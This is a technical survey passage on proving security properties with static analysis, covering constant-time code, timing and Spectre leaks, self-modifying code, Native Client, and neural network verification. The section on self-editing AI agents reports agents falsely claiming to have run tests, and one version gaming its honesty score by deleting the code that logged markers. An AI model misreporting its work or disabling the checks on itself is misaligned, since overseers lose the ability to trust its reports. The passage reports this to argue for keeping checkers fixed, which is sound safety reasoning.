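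Intervals are not always enough. If a program returns its public input, both copies return the same number, but proving this requires a relational domain. The number of path pairs can also grow quickly, since a program with 1,000 paths has a million pairs.

Loops are another difficulty for the symbolic execution that Tiraboschi and colleagues use, which follows each path with formulas in place of numbers and has to stop after a set number of loop iterations. By itself, it could not prove that a safe program was safe when the program's loop could run any number of times. Taint tracking could, because the loop depended only on public variables. Their tool, RedSoundRSE, therefore compares pairs of paths up to the iteration limit and uses taint tracking for any further iterations. It is still sound, and it can produce counterexamples for leaks that appear before the limit.

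### Sets of sets of runs

Noninterference holds when all runs with the same public input give the same output. The set of all possible outputs is not enough to check this. A program that returns its public input and one that returns its secret can both return every integer, but only the second leaks. Grouping the runs by public input distinguishes them, because each group has a single output in the first program, while a group in the second contains every integer.

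Assaf, Naumann and colleagues (2016), in *Hypercollecting Semantics and its Application to Static Analysis of Information Flow*, built an analysis on this idea. Their hypercollecting semantics defines how each program step transforms a set of sets of runs, and an abstract domain then over-approximates the result. One of their domains counts values. For a collection 𝕍 of sets of values,

α(𝕍) = the largest |V| for any V in 𝕍,

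γ(n) = all sets with at most n values.

A constant has one value. If two variables have at most n₁ and n₂ values, their sum has at most n₁ × n₂. After a branch on a public condition, the analyser uses the larger of the two branches' counts, because all the runs in a group take the same branch. After a branch on a secret condition, it adds the counts for any variable that the branches may change, because runs in the same group may take different branches.

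This gives y at most 1 + 1 = 2 values in both test programs, which is right for `is_positive` and a false alarm for `always_one`. Adding the interval domain removes the false alarm because the interval for y in `always_one` is [1, 1], which contains one integer, so the analyser lowers the count to 1.

| Method | `always_one` (safe) | `is_positive` (leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Marks that follow only data | no alarm | misses the leak |
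| Static taint tracking, including branches | false alarm | alarm |
| Two copies | proof | counterexample |
| Counting values | false alarm | at most 2 values |
| Counting values, with intervals | proof | at most 2 values |

Assaf and colleagues also prove a program that seems to leak its secret outright. In this version, p is public:

```
while secret != p:
    secret = secret - 1
return secret
```

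The loop can end only when `secret` equals p, so the returned value reveals nothing new. The analyser proves this by giving both sides of the equality the smaller of their two counts, a refinement that many earlier analyses reportedly overlooked. But the number of iterations is the original secret minus p, so anyone who can time the loop precisely learns the secret.

### Constant-time code

Cryptographers protect against such observers with constant-time programming. A secret must not influence which branch runs, which memory addresses the program uses, or the operands of any instruction whose duration depends on its operands. Blazy, Pichardie and Trieu (2019) point out in *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations by Abstract Interpretation* that the name is misleading, because the running time may vary as long as it does not vary with the secret.

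They express the rule as a leakage model, which assigns an observation to each step. The observer sees the value of the condition at an `if` or `while`, the address at a memory access, and nothing at any other step. A program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same sequence of observations. This is noninterference for an observer who sees more than the output. `always_one` is not constant-time, because its branch reveals whether the secret is positive.

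RSA decryption raises a number g to a secret power d and keeps the remainder modulo n. The textbook method, square-and-multiply, goes through the bits of d from the highest to the lowest:

```
r = 1
for bit in bits(d):
    r = r * r % n
    if bit == 1:
        r = r * g % n
```

If d is 13, or 1101 in binary, the conditions at the `if` are true, true, false, true, so the observations reveal every bit of the key. Even an observer who knows only the total time can estimate how many bits are 1, because each 1 requires an extra multiplication.

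The usual repair is to multiply every time and then choose the result by arithmetic. The last two lines become

```
    t = r * g % n
    r = r ^ ((r ^ t) & -bit)
```

where ^ is bitwise "exclusive or". If the bit is 1, −1 is a word of all ones, and the expression gives t. If the bit is 0, the expression leaves r unchanged. This way of selecting a value comes from slides by Blazy (2019), in *Formal Verification of a Constant Time*. The repaired loop performs two multiplications per bit, counting squarings, whereas the original averages one and a half, so it does a third more work. It must also run for a fixed number of iterations to hide the length of d, and compute the remainders by a method whose duration doesn't depend on r. Storing r and t in a table and reading entry number `bit` would remove the branch too, but then the address would depend on the secret.

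Almeida and colleagues show that repairing one leak can easily leave another. Their example copies part of an array, starting at a secret position. The first version tests whether each element lies in the part to copy, so its branches reveal the position. The second replaces the test with arithmetic, but it keeps writing to the first output cell until it reaches the secret position and then moves on to later cells, so the addresses it writes to reveal the position. It also computes a remainder, which some processors do in variable time. The third version goes through every output cell for every input element. Copying 100 elements out of 1,000 then takes 100,000 steps instead of about 1,000.

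### What tools have verified

Blazy and colleagues added taint tracking to Verasco, the C analyser with a machine-checked soundness proof. Taint tracking suits this rule better than it suits noninterference of outputs. For example, its alarm on `always_one` is false if only the output matters, but correct if the observer can see which branch the program takes.

The harder part is distinguishing secret from public data in memory. The SHA-256 hash function in NaCl, a cryptographic library, stores data derived from the secret in the same C structure as a public counter, and later branches on the counter. An analyser that treats the structure as one block of memory must classify the counter as secret. For that reason, ct-verif, a tool by Almeida and colleagues, failed on this program. Verasco tracks each memory cell separately, and Blazy and colleagues used it to verify the program in under two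 seconds.

| Program | Library | Lines of C | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaCha20 cipher | NaCl | 307 | 0.34 s | constant-time |
| SHA-512 hash | mbedTLS | 399 | 0.58 s | constant-time |
| SHA-256 hash | NaCl | 287 | 1.85 s | constant-time |
| AES cipher without look-up tables | BearSSL | 766 | 1.97 s | constant-time |
| AES cipher with look-up tables | not given | 1,399 | 41 s | leaks |
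| Random sampling for encryption | Open Quantum Safe | 1,142 | 31 s | constant-time if its random generator is |
| Elliptic-curve arithmetic | curve25519-donna | 608 | 586 s | constant-time |
| Encryption with authentication (MEE-CBC) | built from NaCl parts | 939 | 933 s | constant-time |

Sixteen of the 18 programs passed. The tool correctly rejected the other two, AES and DES, because they read tables at positions that depend on secret data. The user has to mark the secrets, and for some programs Blazy and colleagues also had to tell Verasco to unroll loops.

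An earlier version of their paper wrongly listed NaCl's SHA-512 as verified because a bug in their changes to Verasco had made the analysis fail silently. Verasco's soundness proof did not cover those changes.

ct-verif builds a product program, but it avoids the million pairs of paths. Two runs of a constant-time program must take the same path, so the tool only has to pair each path with itself and check that the runs never diverge. Almeida and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq to prove, for a small language, that a program is constant-time exactly when no check in its product program can fail. They applied the tool to code from NaCl, OpenSSL and other libraries. Blazy and colleagues found that it verified about as many programs as theirs, and that their own tool ran between ten times slower and ten times faster, depending on the program.

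Amazon's encryption library s2n shows why such checks are useful. Soon after its release, it needed two patches against timing attacks, and the second dealt with a leak that the first had introduced. Code review and testing had missed both leaks. The library's automated checks now include ct-verif, but CRoCS, a university security group, reports on its page *ct verif* that the tool is applied to only two functions, totaling fewer than 100 lines.

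### When the machine reveals more than the model

A constant-time proof covers only the observations in its leakage model. Attackers have repeatedly found others.

A proof about source code covers only the branches in the source, but an attacker times the compiled program. If a compiler detects that the masking expression in the exponentiation loop only chooses between two values, it may replace the expression with a faster branch. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) describes the same problem in code that compares two blocks of memory, where optimisers can replace the constant-time version with one that is faster on average but leaks information through its timing.

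Blazy and colleagues inspected the verified C compiler CompCert and conjectured that it preserves the constant-time property, since it adds no conditional branches and any memory accesses it adds are at fixed positions on the stack. CompCert's ordinary correctness proof does not establish this, because it covers a program's results and not its timing. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues later gave a machine-checked proof for a slightly modified CompCert in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*. The 2025 work on nondeterministic programs also uses machine-checked proofs to extend the guarantee from source code to assembly. Mainstream compilers have no such proof. For them, ct-verif reduces the risk by analysing the program after most optimisations, but it does not check the final translation to machine code.

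Division caused a different failure. Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, divides numbers that depend on secrets by the constant 3,329. Compilers often replace division by a constant with multiplication, but at lower optimisation settings they may emit a division instruction, which on some processors takes longer for some numbers than others. Researchers used these timing differences to recover secret keys in the KyberSlash attack, disclosed in 2023. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs* reports a similar exploitable leak in HQC, another candidate for post-quantum encryption. The leakage model of Blazy and colleagues treats arithmetic as leaking nothing, so it would allow this division. They had listed multiplication and division as future work.

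Kyber's maintainers replaced the division by 3,329 with code that multiplies by 80,635 and discards the lowest 28 bits. Since 2²⁸/80,635 is about 3,329.02, this almost always gives the same whole number. But it gives 0 instead of 1 for an input of 3,329, so they also had to adjust the rounding step before it. The proof can be repaired by letting the observer see the operands of every division. Under this stricter model, *Smooth, Integrated Proofs* can prove that code without the division instruction is constant-time.

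Speculative execution undermines the assumption that a program only reads memory on the path it takes. Suppose an attacker chooses i in this code:

```
if i < length:
    x = a[i]
    z = b[x]
```

If i is too large, the program skips both reads, and the model records only that the condition was false. But a processor may predict that the condition is true and start reading before finishing the comparison. It then loads a value from beyond the end of the array, possibly a secret, and uses it as an address. When the comparison shows that the prediction was wrong, the processor discards x and z, but the cache still holds the memory it read from b, and the attacker can find out which part of b was read. Researchers published this attack, called Spectre, in 2018.

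The repair was a stronger property, speculative constant-time, which assumes that the attacker controls the processor's prediction at each branch and can observe memory accesses on mispredicted paths. Programmers can satisfy it by making the processor wait at dangerous branches, or by masking a loaded value so that it becomes zero whenever the prediction was wrong. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (2025) shows with examples from GCC that compilers can undo this protection too, and proves that a small model compiler does not. The property covers only branch mispredictions, but processors also predict other things, such as the destinations of computed jumps.

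### A password check has to reveal something

A login program must tell the user whether a guess was right. Strict noninterference forbids this, because the answer depends on the stored password. Security researchers have therefore developed weaker guarantees that still limit what a program reveals.

Declassification names the information that a program may release. In the notation of Assaf and Naumann, the policy for a password check would be

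assume the runs agree on `guess` and on `guess == password`; run the check; assert that they agree on `result`.

The proof then compares only runs with the same permitted answer, and any other difference in the result is a leak.

This policy covers only the result, so it allows a check that stops at the first wrong letter. An attacker who can time that check learns how many letters at the start of a guess are right and can find the password one letter at a time. For eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, compared with about 209 billion possible passwords. The policy also has to cover branches and memory addresses. A constant-time check compares every letter, combines the differences, and tests the combined value only at the end.

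ct-verif supports a form of declassification by letting the user mark outputs as public. One NaCl function checks whether a message is authentic and decrypts it only if it is. That branch depends on the secret key, but the function announces the outcome anyway, so the branch gives away nothing more. ct-verif can accept this code, whereas the tool of Blazy and colleagues has no way to make the exception.

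Abstract noninterference instead limits the observer to seeing a property of a value, such as its sign or whether it is even, as Mastroeni (2013) describes in *Abstract interpretation-based approaches to Security*. Suppose an eavesdropper on an encrypted connection sees only the length of the login program's reply. "Welcome" and "Denied" have different lengths, so the eavesdropper learns the outcome. If the program pads both replies to the same length, it satisfies abstract noninterference for this observer, although the user still sees the answer. The framework can also specify which property of the secret the observer may learn. Mastroeni notes that a program can keep less private from an attacker who observes more precisely.

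Her survey also connects noninterference to completeness, which no useful abstract domain has for every program. Noninterference holds exactly when the abstraction that lets the secret have any value is complete for the program. For example, running `is_positive` on the secret 5 and then applying the abstraction gives 1, but applying the abstraction first gives a result that may be 0 or 1. Because the two answers differ, the program leaks.

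The third approach measures the leak in bits. For a fixed public input, Assaf and colleagues count the possible outputs and take the base-2 logarithm. A password check has two possible outputs, so it leaks at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit per guess. A one-bit leak by this measure at most doubles the attacker's chance of naming the secret. For a random four-digit PIN, one guess raises that chance from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

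Bounds for repeated guesses can be very loose. At most one of ten different PIN guesses can be right, so only 11 combinations of answers can occur, and the attacker's true chance of finding the PIN is 11 in 10,000. An analyser that counts each yes-or-no answer separately misses this relationship and allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits, which puts the chance at up to about 10%. Assaf and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own domain, which reports two bits for a pair of related variables that leaks only one, and they suggest using a relational domain to fix it. If the program instead answered "is the PIN at least this number?", it would still leak one bit per question, but ten well-chosen questions could produce all 1,024 combinations and leave the attacker with about ten PINs to try.

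## Proving that a program cannot change its own code

Every proof described so far assumes that the machine runs the same program the analyser read. A program that overwrites its own instructions breaks this assumption. For example, if an attacker replaces the comparison in a constant-time password check with an instruction that always accepts, the check no longer protects anyone.

Programs also create or change code for ordinary reasons. Operating systems copy programs from disk into memory and run them, and browsers compile JavaScript to machine code while a page is open. *Abstract Self Modifying Machines* (Godfroy, 2014) defines a program as something a machine can execute, and data as something it can read and write. C and Java keep the two separate, but Python's `exec` runs a string as code, and in machine code both are numbers in the same memory.

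### Fixed code, no new code and fixed behaviour

The claim that a program cannot change itself can mean several things. Let C be the set of addresses that hold the program's code at the start, M_t(a) the content of address a after t steps, and pc_t the address of the next instruction. The weakest claim is fixed code, which means that no write ever changes the program's instructions:

M_t(a) = M₀(a) for all a in C and all t.

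The claim of no new code adds that the program never runs anything it loaded or generated later:

pc_t ∈ C for all t.

Both are safety properties, because a single finite run that overwrites an instruction or jumps outside C refutes them.

Fixed behaviour means that nothing the program stores changes how it responds later. If R(d, i) is its response to input i when its stored data is d, then

R(d₁, i) = R(d₂, i) for all i, d₁ and d₂.

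This compares two runs. It is noninterference, with the stored data in place of the secret.

An interpreter shows how far apart these claims are. Here is a very small one:

```
def run(script):
    x = 0
    for command in script:
        if command == "add":
            x = x + 1
        if command == "double":
            x = 2 * x
    return x
```

Suppose a program starts at 0 and follows a script, where "add" adds 1 and "double" multiplies by 2. The script "add, double" gives 2 and "double, add" gives 1, so editing the script changes what the program does without changing its code. The Python interpreter works the same way on a larger scale, since its machine code can stay fixed while it runs any Python program. Predicting everything the interpreter might do would mean predicting what every possible Python program does.

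An analyser can still prove claims that hold for every script. In `run`, x starts at 0 and neither command can make it negative, so an interval analysis gives [0, +∞) for any script. But a literal requirement of fixed behaviour would rule out most useful software, including a text editor that remembers the user's font size. A practical specification would have to list the changes in behaviour that stored data may cause, much as declassification lists the secrets that a program may reveal.

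| Program | Fixed code | No new code | Fixed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| `run`, with a script that users can edit | yes | yes | no |
| Browser engine that compiles scripts to machine code | yes | no | no |
| Compressed program that unpacks itself into free memory and always does the same job | yes | no | yes |
| Program that overwrites its own instructions on command | no | no | no |

### Keeping code and data apart

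To prove that a program cannot change its own code, an analyser can bound the address of every write. Suppose the code occupies addresses 0 to 999 and the program writes only to position i of an array that starts at 2000. If the analyser shows that i lies in [0, 799], every write lands between 2000 and 2799 and cannot reach the code. For C programs, a proof that every write stays inside a variable, such as the one Astrée gives, provides most of what is needed, because no C variable overlaps the code.

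Hardware can enforce the same separation without any analysis. Operating systems divide memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and tell the processor which pages a program may write to or execute. Under a policy called W^X ("write xor execute"), which OpenBSD adopted in 2003, no page is ever both writable and executable. If a program tries to write to its code, it crashes.

W^X alone does not rule out new code. A program can put instructions in a writable page, request that the operating system make the page executable instead of writable, and jump to it. Compilers inside browsers work this way. To rule out new code, the operating system must also refuse such requests.

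WebAssembly, a portable code format that browsers have supported since 2017, separates code from data in the language itself. A program keeps its data in one large array, and its load and store instructions take positions in that array. The code lies outside the array, so a store instruction cannot refer to it. Jumps can go only to marked places in the same function. For a computed call, the program picks a function by its number in a table, and the browser checks that the function has the expected type.

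The format itself therefore prevents a program from changing its own code, provided that the browser's WebAssembly compiler is correct. JavaScript on the same page can still add new code by compiling another WebAssembly module and putting its functions in the table. A memory error inside the array can also change the program's behaviour without changing its code, by overwriting a stored function number so that the program calls a different function of the same type.

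### Hidden instructions and Native Client's rules

Before WebAssembly, Google's Chrome browser used a system called Native Client to run untrusted machine code for x86 processors. Yee, Sehr and colleagues describe in *Native Client* (2009) how the operating system makes the loaded code read-only, while the processor's segment registers confine the program's jumps to its code and its data accesses to its own 256 MB of memory. The checker that examines the code before it runs therefore doesn't need to work out where each write goes. It only has to make sure that no instruction changes the segment registers or calls the operating system directly.

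On x86 processors, it is hard to know which instructions a program contains because instructions vary in length and a jump can land in the middle of one. For example, the five bytes B8 CD 80 00 00 put the number 32,973 in a register. If a jump lands on the second byte, the processor reads CD 80, which is a system call on Linux. The program has then run an instruction that a checker decoding from the first byte would miss, even though no byte has changed.

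Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, in *RockSalt*, summarise the checker's policy in five rules:

1. Reading the code from its first byte gives only permitted instructions, none of which changes the segment registers.
2. An instruction begins at every 32nd byte.
3. Directly before every computed jump, an instruction rounds the target down to a multiple of 32.
4. The rounding instruction and the jump lie in the same 32-byte block.
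5. Every jump to a fixed address lands at the start of an instruction, and never on a computed jump.

For example, rounding turns the target 1,003 into 992, where rule 2 guarantees that an instruction begins. Rules 4 and 5 stop the program from jumping past the rounding instruction.

These rules are enough to prove that the program runs only instructions the checker has seen. An ordinary instruction leads to the next one in the list, a fixed jump leads to an address the checker has examined, and a computed jump leads to a multiple of 32. Each step therefore leads from one known instruction to another, so by induction the program never reaches an unknown one. An abstract interpreter uses the same argument for loops, but here the designers chose the invariant in advance, so the checker needs no widening.

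Developers have to use a modified compiler, which inserts the rounding instructions and pads the code so that instructions line up with the blocks. Nobody has to trust this compiler, because the checker rejects code that breaks the rules. Yee and colleagues measured an average slowdown of less than 5% on a standard set of benchmarks, with a worst case of 13%. One program's code grew by 57%.

### A checker with a machine-checked proof

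Google's original checker had fewer than 600 C statements and processed about 30 MB of code per second. Even so, entrants in a public contest run by Google found exploitable bugs in early versions. In 2012, Morrisett and colleagues presented a replacement, RockSalt, and used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that its method is correct.

RockSalt's core is about 80 lines of Rocq, translated by hand into fewer than 100 lines of C. Most of the detail is in tables of permitted byte patterns, generated automatically from a description of the instruction set. On a program compiled from 200,000 lines of C, RockSalt took 0.24 seconds and Google's checker took 0.90. An earlier verified system for ARM processors, which combined abstract interpretation with a general theorem prover, needed about two and a half hours for a program of 300 instructions. RockSalt is much faster than the ARM system because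 it only looks up the program's bytes in its tables and needs no theorem prover while checking.

The theorem is that if RockSalt accepts a program, then at every step the code bytes are the ones RockSalt checked and execution stays inside the code. The program therefore cannot change its code or run new code. The proof is about 10,000 lines long, on top of 5,000 lines for the model of the processor and the checker.

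The model itself was easy to get wrong. Morrisett and colleagues had one bit wrong in a rare form of the MOV instruction, which copies data. They noticed only when they failed to prove that every byte sequence has a single meaning. Tests on more than 10 million instructions executed by compiled programs had missed the error because compilers rarely produce that form.

RockSalt's model leaves out floating-point instructions, interrupts and threads, although Native Client lets programs start threads. The theorem also assumes that the code and data segments do not overlap. In the layout that Yee and colleagues describe, the data segment covers the program's whole 256 MB region, including its code, and only page protection stops writes to the code. The model does not include page protection, so in that layout the operating system has to keep the code from changing, and the theorem does not prove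 that it does.

One of the programs RockSalt accepted was a Perl interpreter. The checker was right to accept it, since the interpreter's machine code never changes, but the interpreter will run any Perl script it receives.

### Machine code that follows no rules

Ordinary programs do not follow Native Client's rules, so analysing them is a circular problem. An analyser must determine where the jumps lead to identify which bytes are instructions. But a jump's target is often a number in a register, and bounding that number requires analysing the instructions that computed it.

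Analysers usually alternate between decoding instructions and bounding the values in registers. The analyser starts at the program's entry point, adds any jump targets it finds, and repeats both steps until it finds nothing new. If every step over-approximates, the result covers all runs.

This works only if the bounds are tight. Suppose a program jumps to address 1000 + 4i, where i is an integer from 0 to 3. Intervals give the range [1000, 1012], which contains 13 addresses, but only four are real targets. At the other nine, the analyser may decode hidden instructions that never run, and these may appear to write to memory or jump elsewhere. A domain that tracks multiples of 4 solves the problem, as tracking multiples of 3 did for the counting loop. But if the analyser has no bound on the register, it must assume the jump could go anywhere, and the analysis proves nothing useful. A write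 causes a similar problem if the analyser doesn't know its address precisely, because the write may have changed the address to which a function returns.

Malware writers exploit these difficulties. Sabatier and Thierry worked on disassembling programs that modify themselves and contain overlapping instructions, two tricks that defeated the standard tools of the time. Their method combines static disassembly with observation of real runs. This helps analysts understand a virus, but it doesn't guarantee anything about runs that nobody observed.

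### Analysing programs that rewrite themselves

In 2014, Sandrine Blazy, Vincent Laporte and David Pichardie presented an analyser for self-modifying machine code, with a machine-checked proof that it is sound. The analyser treats instructions as ordinary memory contents. At each step, it decodes the next instruction from its current description of memory.

Suppose address 10 holds the instruction "add 1 to x", and on some paths the program replaces it with "add 2 to x". The analyser's description of address 10 must allow both instructions. When the analysis reaches address 10, the analyser applies the transfer function for each instruction and joins the results, so if x was 0, it is now in [1, 2].

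Precision depends on how the analyser represents the numbers that encode instructions. If 500 and 504 encode the two additions, the interval [500, 504] also includes 501, 502 and 503, one of which might encode a jump. A set containing just 500 and 504 excludes these extra values. An unknown write address is a more serious problem, because the write might have changed any instruction in the program.

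Blazy, Laporte and Pichardie ran their analyser on several self-modifying programs from a 2007 collection, where they were verified with hand-written proofs. The analyser found its invariants automatically, but it works on a simplified machine language, not the full x86 instruction set. It proves memory safety for every version of the code that can arise, so a program can pass even if it changes its own code.

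Mila Dalla Preda, Roberto Giacobazzi and Saumya Debray studied malware that rewrites itself to escape detection. They divide a program's run into phases, and a new phase begins when the program executes an instruction that it has changed. A program with fixed code therefore has only one phase. Their analysis summarises the code of all phases as a finite automaton, a diagram whose paths spell out sequences of simplified instructions. Widening merges the versions found so far. The resulting automaton covers every version that the malware can produce, and a virus scanner could use it as a signature.

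For example, suppose the malware's essential instructions are A, B and C, and each new version puts some number of copies of a useless instruction N between A and B and the same number between B and C. An automaton can represent "any number of Ns" in each place, but it cannot require the two numbers to be equal. It therefore also accepts A N B C, which the malware never produces. A harmless program may match the signature for the same reason, causing a false alarm.

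### Strings that become code

JavaScript's `eval` raises the same problem in a high-level language. Vincent Arceri and Isabella Mastroeni developed a sound analysis of it for a small language with numbers, strings and loops. The analysis represents the possible values of each string with a finite automaton. When it reaches an `eval`, it extracts the programs that the automaton allows, builds a control-flow graph for them, and analyses that graph too.

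Mastroeni and Arceri (2021), in *Improving Dynamic Code Analysis by Code Abstraction*, give an example where this loses all precision, slightly adapted here. The starting value of i is unknown:

```
text = "x=5"
while i < 3:
    text = text + "5"
    i = i + 1
eval(text + ";")
```

The program may run `x=5;`, `x=55;`, `x=555;` and so on. If the loop had repeated a whole statement, such as `x=x+1;`, the analyser could have represented the repetition as a loop in the new code. Here the loop repeats only a digit, and no finite control-flow graph contains infinitely many different assignments. The original analysis therefore had to allow every possible string.

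The improved version represents the whole family of assignments with one edge of the graph, "assign to x some number made of 5s". It then simplifies this to something the analyser's numerical domain can express. If the domain records only signs, the edge becomes "assign to x some positive number", which is enough to prove that a later division by x is safe, but not that x is at least 5.

Mastroeni and Arceri had written code to build these graphs, but their analyser could not yet interpret them, and they had not proved the new algorithm sound. For simplicity, they also assumed that every string in the automaton is a valid program. Progress since then has been slow. In Ferrara and colleagues' account of the October 2025 seminar, Arceri lists as a future step adding this kind of analysis to LiSA, an open-source library for building static analysers.

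### AI agents that edit their own scaffolding

Some AI systems are designed to rewrite their own code. A coding agent consists of a language model and its scaffolding, the ordinary software that writes the model's prompts, runs its tools and controls what happens next. In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent edits its own Python scaffolding. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of working versions for later ones to build on. Over 80 rounds, the best score on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%, with no change to the language model.

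A fixed-code proof establishes very little about such a system. The Python interpreter's machine code could satisfy RockSalt's theorem throughout while the agent it runs changes completely. Updating the language model's weights would not violate a fixed-code guarantee either, because the weights are data to the program that runs the model. A claim that the agent's Python files stay fixed would be false, because the system is designed to change them.

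The alternative is to check every new version before it runs. A sound checker for some property P accepts only programs that have P. If the checker never changes and nothing runs without its approval, then every version that runs has P, however many rewrites came before it. In 2011, a Google team extended Native Client to support compilers that generate code while running. The system checks each new piece of machine code before making it executable. Linux's eBPF verifier likewise checks eBPF programs before they run in the kernel.

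The guarantee covers only P. A checker like RockSalt can confirm within a second that a new version stays inside its own memory, which is useful for an agent that nobody fully understands, but it cannot show whether the new version is better or more honest than the old one. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would change its code only after proving that the change was useful. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impractical for most changes and used benchmark tests instead, with the agents confined to a sandbox.

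One of their experiments shows why the agent must not be able to change the checker. Agents sometimes falsely claimed to have run tests, and the researchers used special markers in the logs of tool use to score how well new versions avoided this. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, without fixing the false claims. In a system that rewrites itself, fixed code is therefore most useful in the checker and in everything that supplies its evidence.

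## Trained neural networks

The program that runs a neural network reads the weights as ordinary data, but they determine nearly everything the network does. A network computes its output in layers. Each neuron multiplies values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and usually applies a simple non-linear function. The most common is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

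A neural network's code is easier to analyse than flight-control software. One pass through the network performs the same multiplications for every input, and no loop depends on the input. An analyser therefore needs no widening or ranking function, and intervals are enough to prove that nothing overflows and that every array access stays in bounds. A language model repeats this pass in an outer loop, once for each token it writes.

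It is much harder to analyse what the network's behaviour means. Engineers gave each variable in a flight-control program a purpose, and Astrée's developers could exploit that when they recognised the digital filters. Nobody chose the purpose of a neuron, so a specification for a network usually mentions only inputs and outputs. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

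N(X) ⊆ ψ,

where N is the network, X is a region of inputs and ψ is the set of permitted outputs. A common example is local robustness, which requires every image within a small distance of a given image to get the same label.

### Bounding two neurons

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons, and the output

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A network that adds the outputs of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), computes the absolute value of x. For x in [−1, 1], the true output range is therefore [0, 1]. Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, computes a separate interval for each neuron. Both neurons get [0, 1], so the output gets [0, 2]. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the separate intervals don't record that both neurons depend on x.

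A linear relaxation keeps that connection. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, its output r satisfies

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, and r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three lines form a triangle around the graph of ReLU. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2. When the analyser adds the two bounds, x cancels, leaving an upper bound of 1. The lower bound is 0 because neither neuron's output can be negative, so the analyser finds the exact range, [0, 1].

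DeepPoly and CROWN, two widely used methods, store one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron, written in terms of earlier neurons. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) explains that DeepPoly computes numeric bounds by substituting these linear bounds backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. At each step, DeepPoly uses a neuron's lower or upper bound, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient.

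The analyser can keep only one lower bound per neuron, so instead of using both r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, it has to pick a line r ≥ αz with a slope α from 0 to 1. If it picks α₁ and α₂ for the two neurons in the example, the output is at least (α₁ − α₂)x. Equal slopes give the exact lower bound, 0, while slopes of 0 and 1 give −1. A bad choice makes the bound less precise but still sound, so the verifier α,β-CROWN can safely search for good slopes by gradient ascent, which is closely related to the method used to train networks.

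Zonotopes achieve the same cancellation by representing every value as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Let x = ε₀. A zonotope analysis describes ReLU(x) as 1/4 + ε₀/2 + ε₁/4 and ReLU(−x) as 1/4 − ε₀/2 + ε₂/4, where ε₁ and ε₂ cover the error of approximating each ReLU with a straight line. The ε₀ terms cancel in the sum, and the range is again [0, 1].

### Splitting into cases

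A relaxation can still be too loose. The network y + ReLU(x − y) computes the larger of x and y. If both lie between 0 and 1, so does the output. But the triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output is (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when x and y are both 1. If the specification allows outputs up to 1.2, the analyser raises a false alarm.

Splitting the problem on the sign of the neuron's input fixes this. If x ≥ y, the neuron passes its input on and the output is x. If x < y, the neuron gives 0 and the output is y. The output cannot exceed 1 in either case.

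| Method | Range of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | Upper bound on the larger of x and y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 2] | 2 |
| Linear relaxation | [0, 1] | 1.5 |
| Relaxation with one split | [0, 1] | 1 |
| True answer | [0, 1] | 1 |

Branch and bound automates this. As Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, the verifier first uses a relaxation to compute a number that is positive only if the property holds with some margin. If the number is negative, the verifier splits the problem into two cases by the sign of one neuron and repeats the process on each. It has proved the property once the number is positive in every case. If a case fixes the sign of every neuron, the network is linear in that case and an exact solver can settle it.

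Rice's theorem does not rule out a complete verifier here, because the network has no loops. Given enough time and exact arithmetic, branch and bound always gives a yes or no answer. But n neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, and Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks. One standard test set translates logical formulas into networks with a single hidden layer, so checking a network is at least as hard as solving its formula. Better search can shorten verification, but the worst case remains exponential. Ren and colleagues reduced average verification time by 17% to 30% by splitting on several neurons at once and skipping the cases in between.

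### Limits of convex relaxations

Intervals, triangles and zonotopes are all convex, so if they contain two points, they also contain every point on the line between them. ReLU's graph has a corner, so a convex shape around it must include points that the neuron never produces.

A better network design cannot always avoid the loss of precision. In 2024, Maximilian Baader, Mark Müller, Yuhao Mao and Martin Vechev proved that no ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers gets exact bounds on every box of inputs from relaxations that treat each neuron separately. Matthew Mirman, Baader and Vechev had earlier proved a stronger result for intervals. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness property of those points that intervals cannot prove.

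This limit matters in practice as well as in worst-case theorems. In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best possible relaxation of this kind for networks trained on small images. This relaxation closed little of the gap between the changes verifiers could prove harmless and those attackers could exploit.

Relaxations that describe several neurons together are tighter because they can express relations between the neurons' outputs. Mao, Yani Zhang and Vechev showed that these are also incomplete, but become exact if the analyser first divides the inputs into suitable regions. Branch and bound similarly becomes exact by splitting the problem into cases, as does mixed-integer programming, which represents each neuron's sign by a variable that must be 0 or 1. Both methods can take exponential time.

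Another option is to change the network. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, there is a ReLU network that closely approximates the function and can be analysed almost exactly with intervals. However, the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to train such a network.

### Collision avoidance

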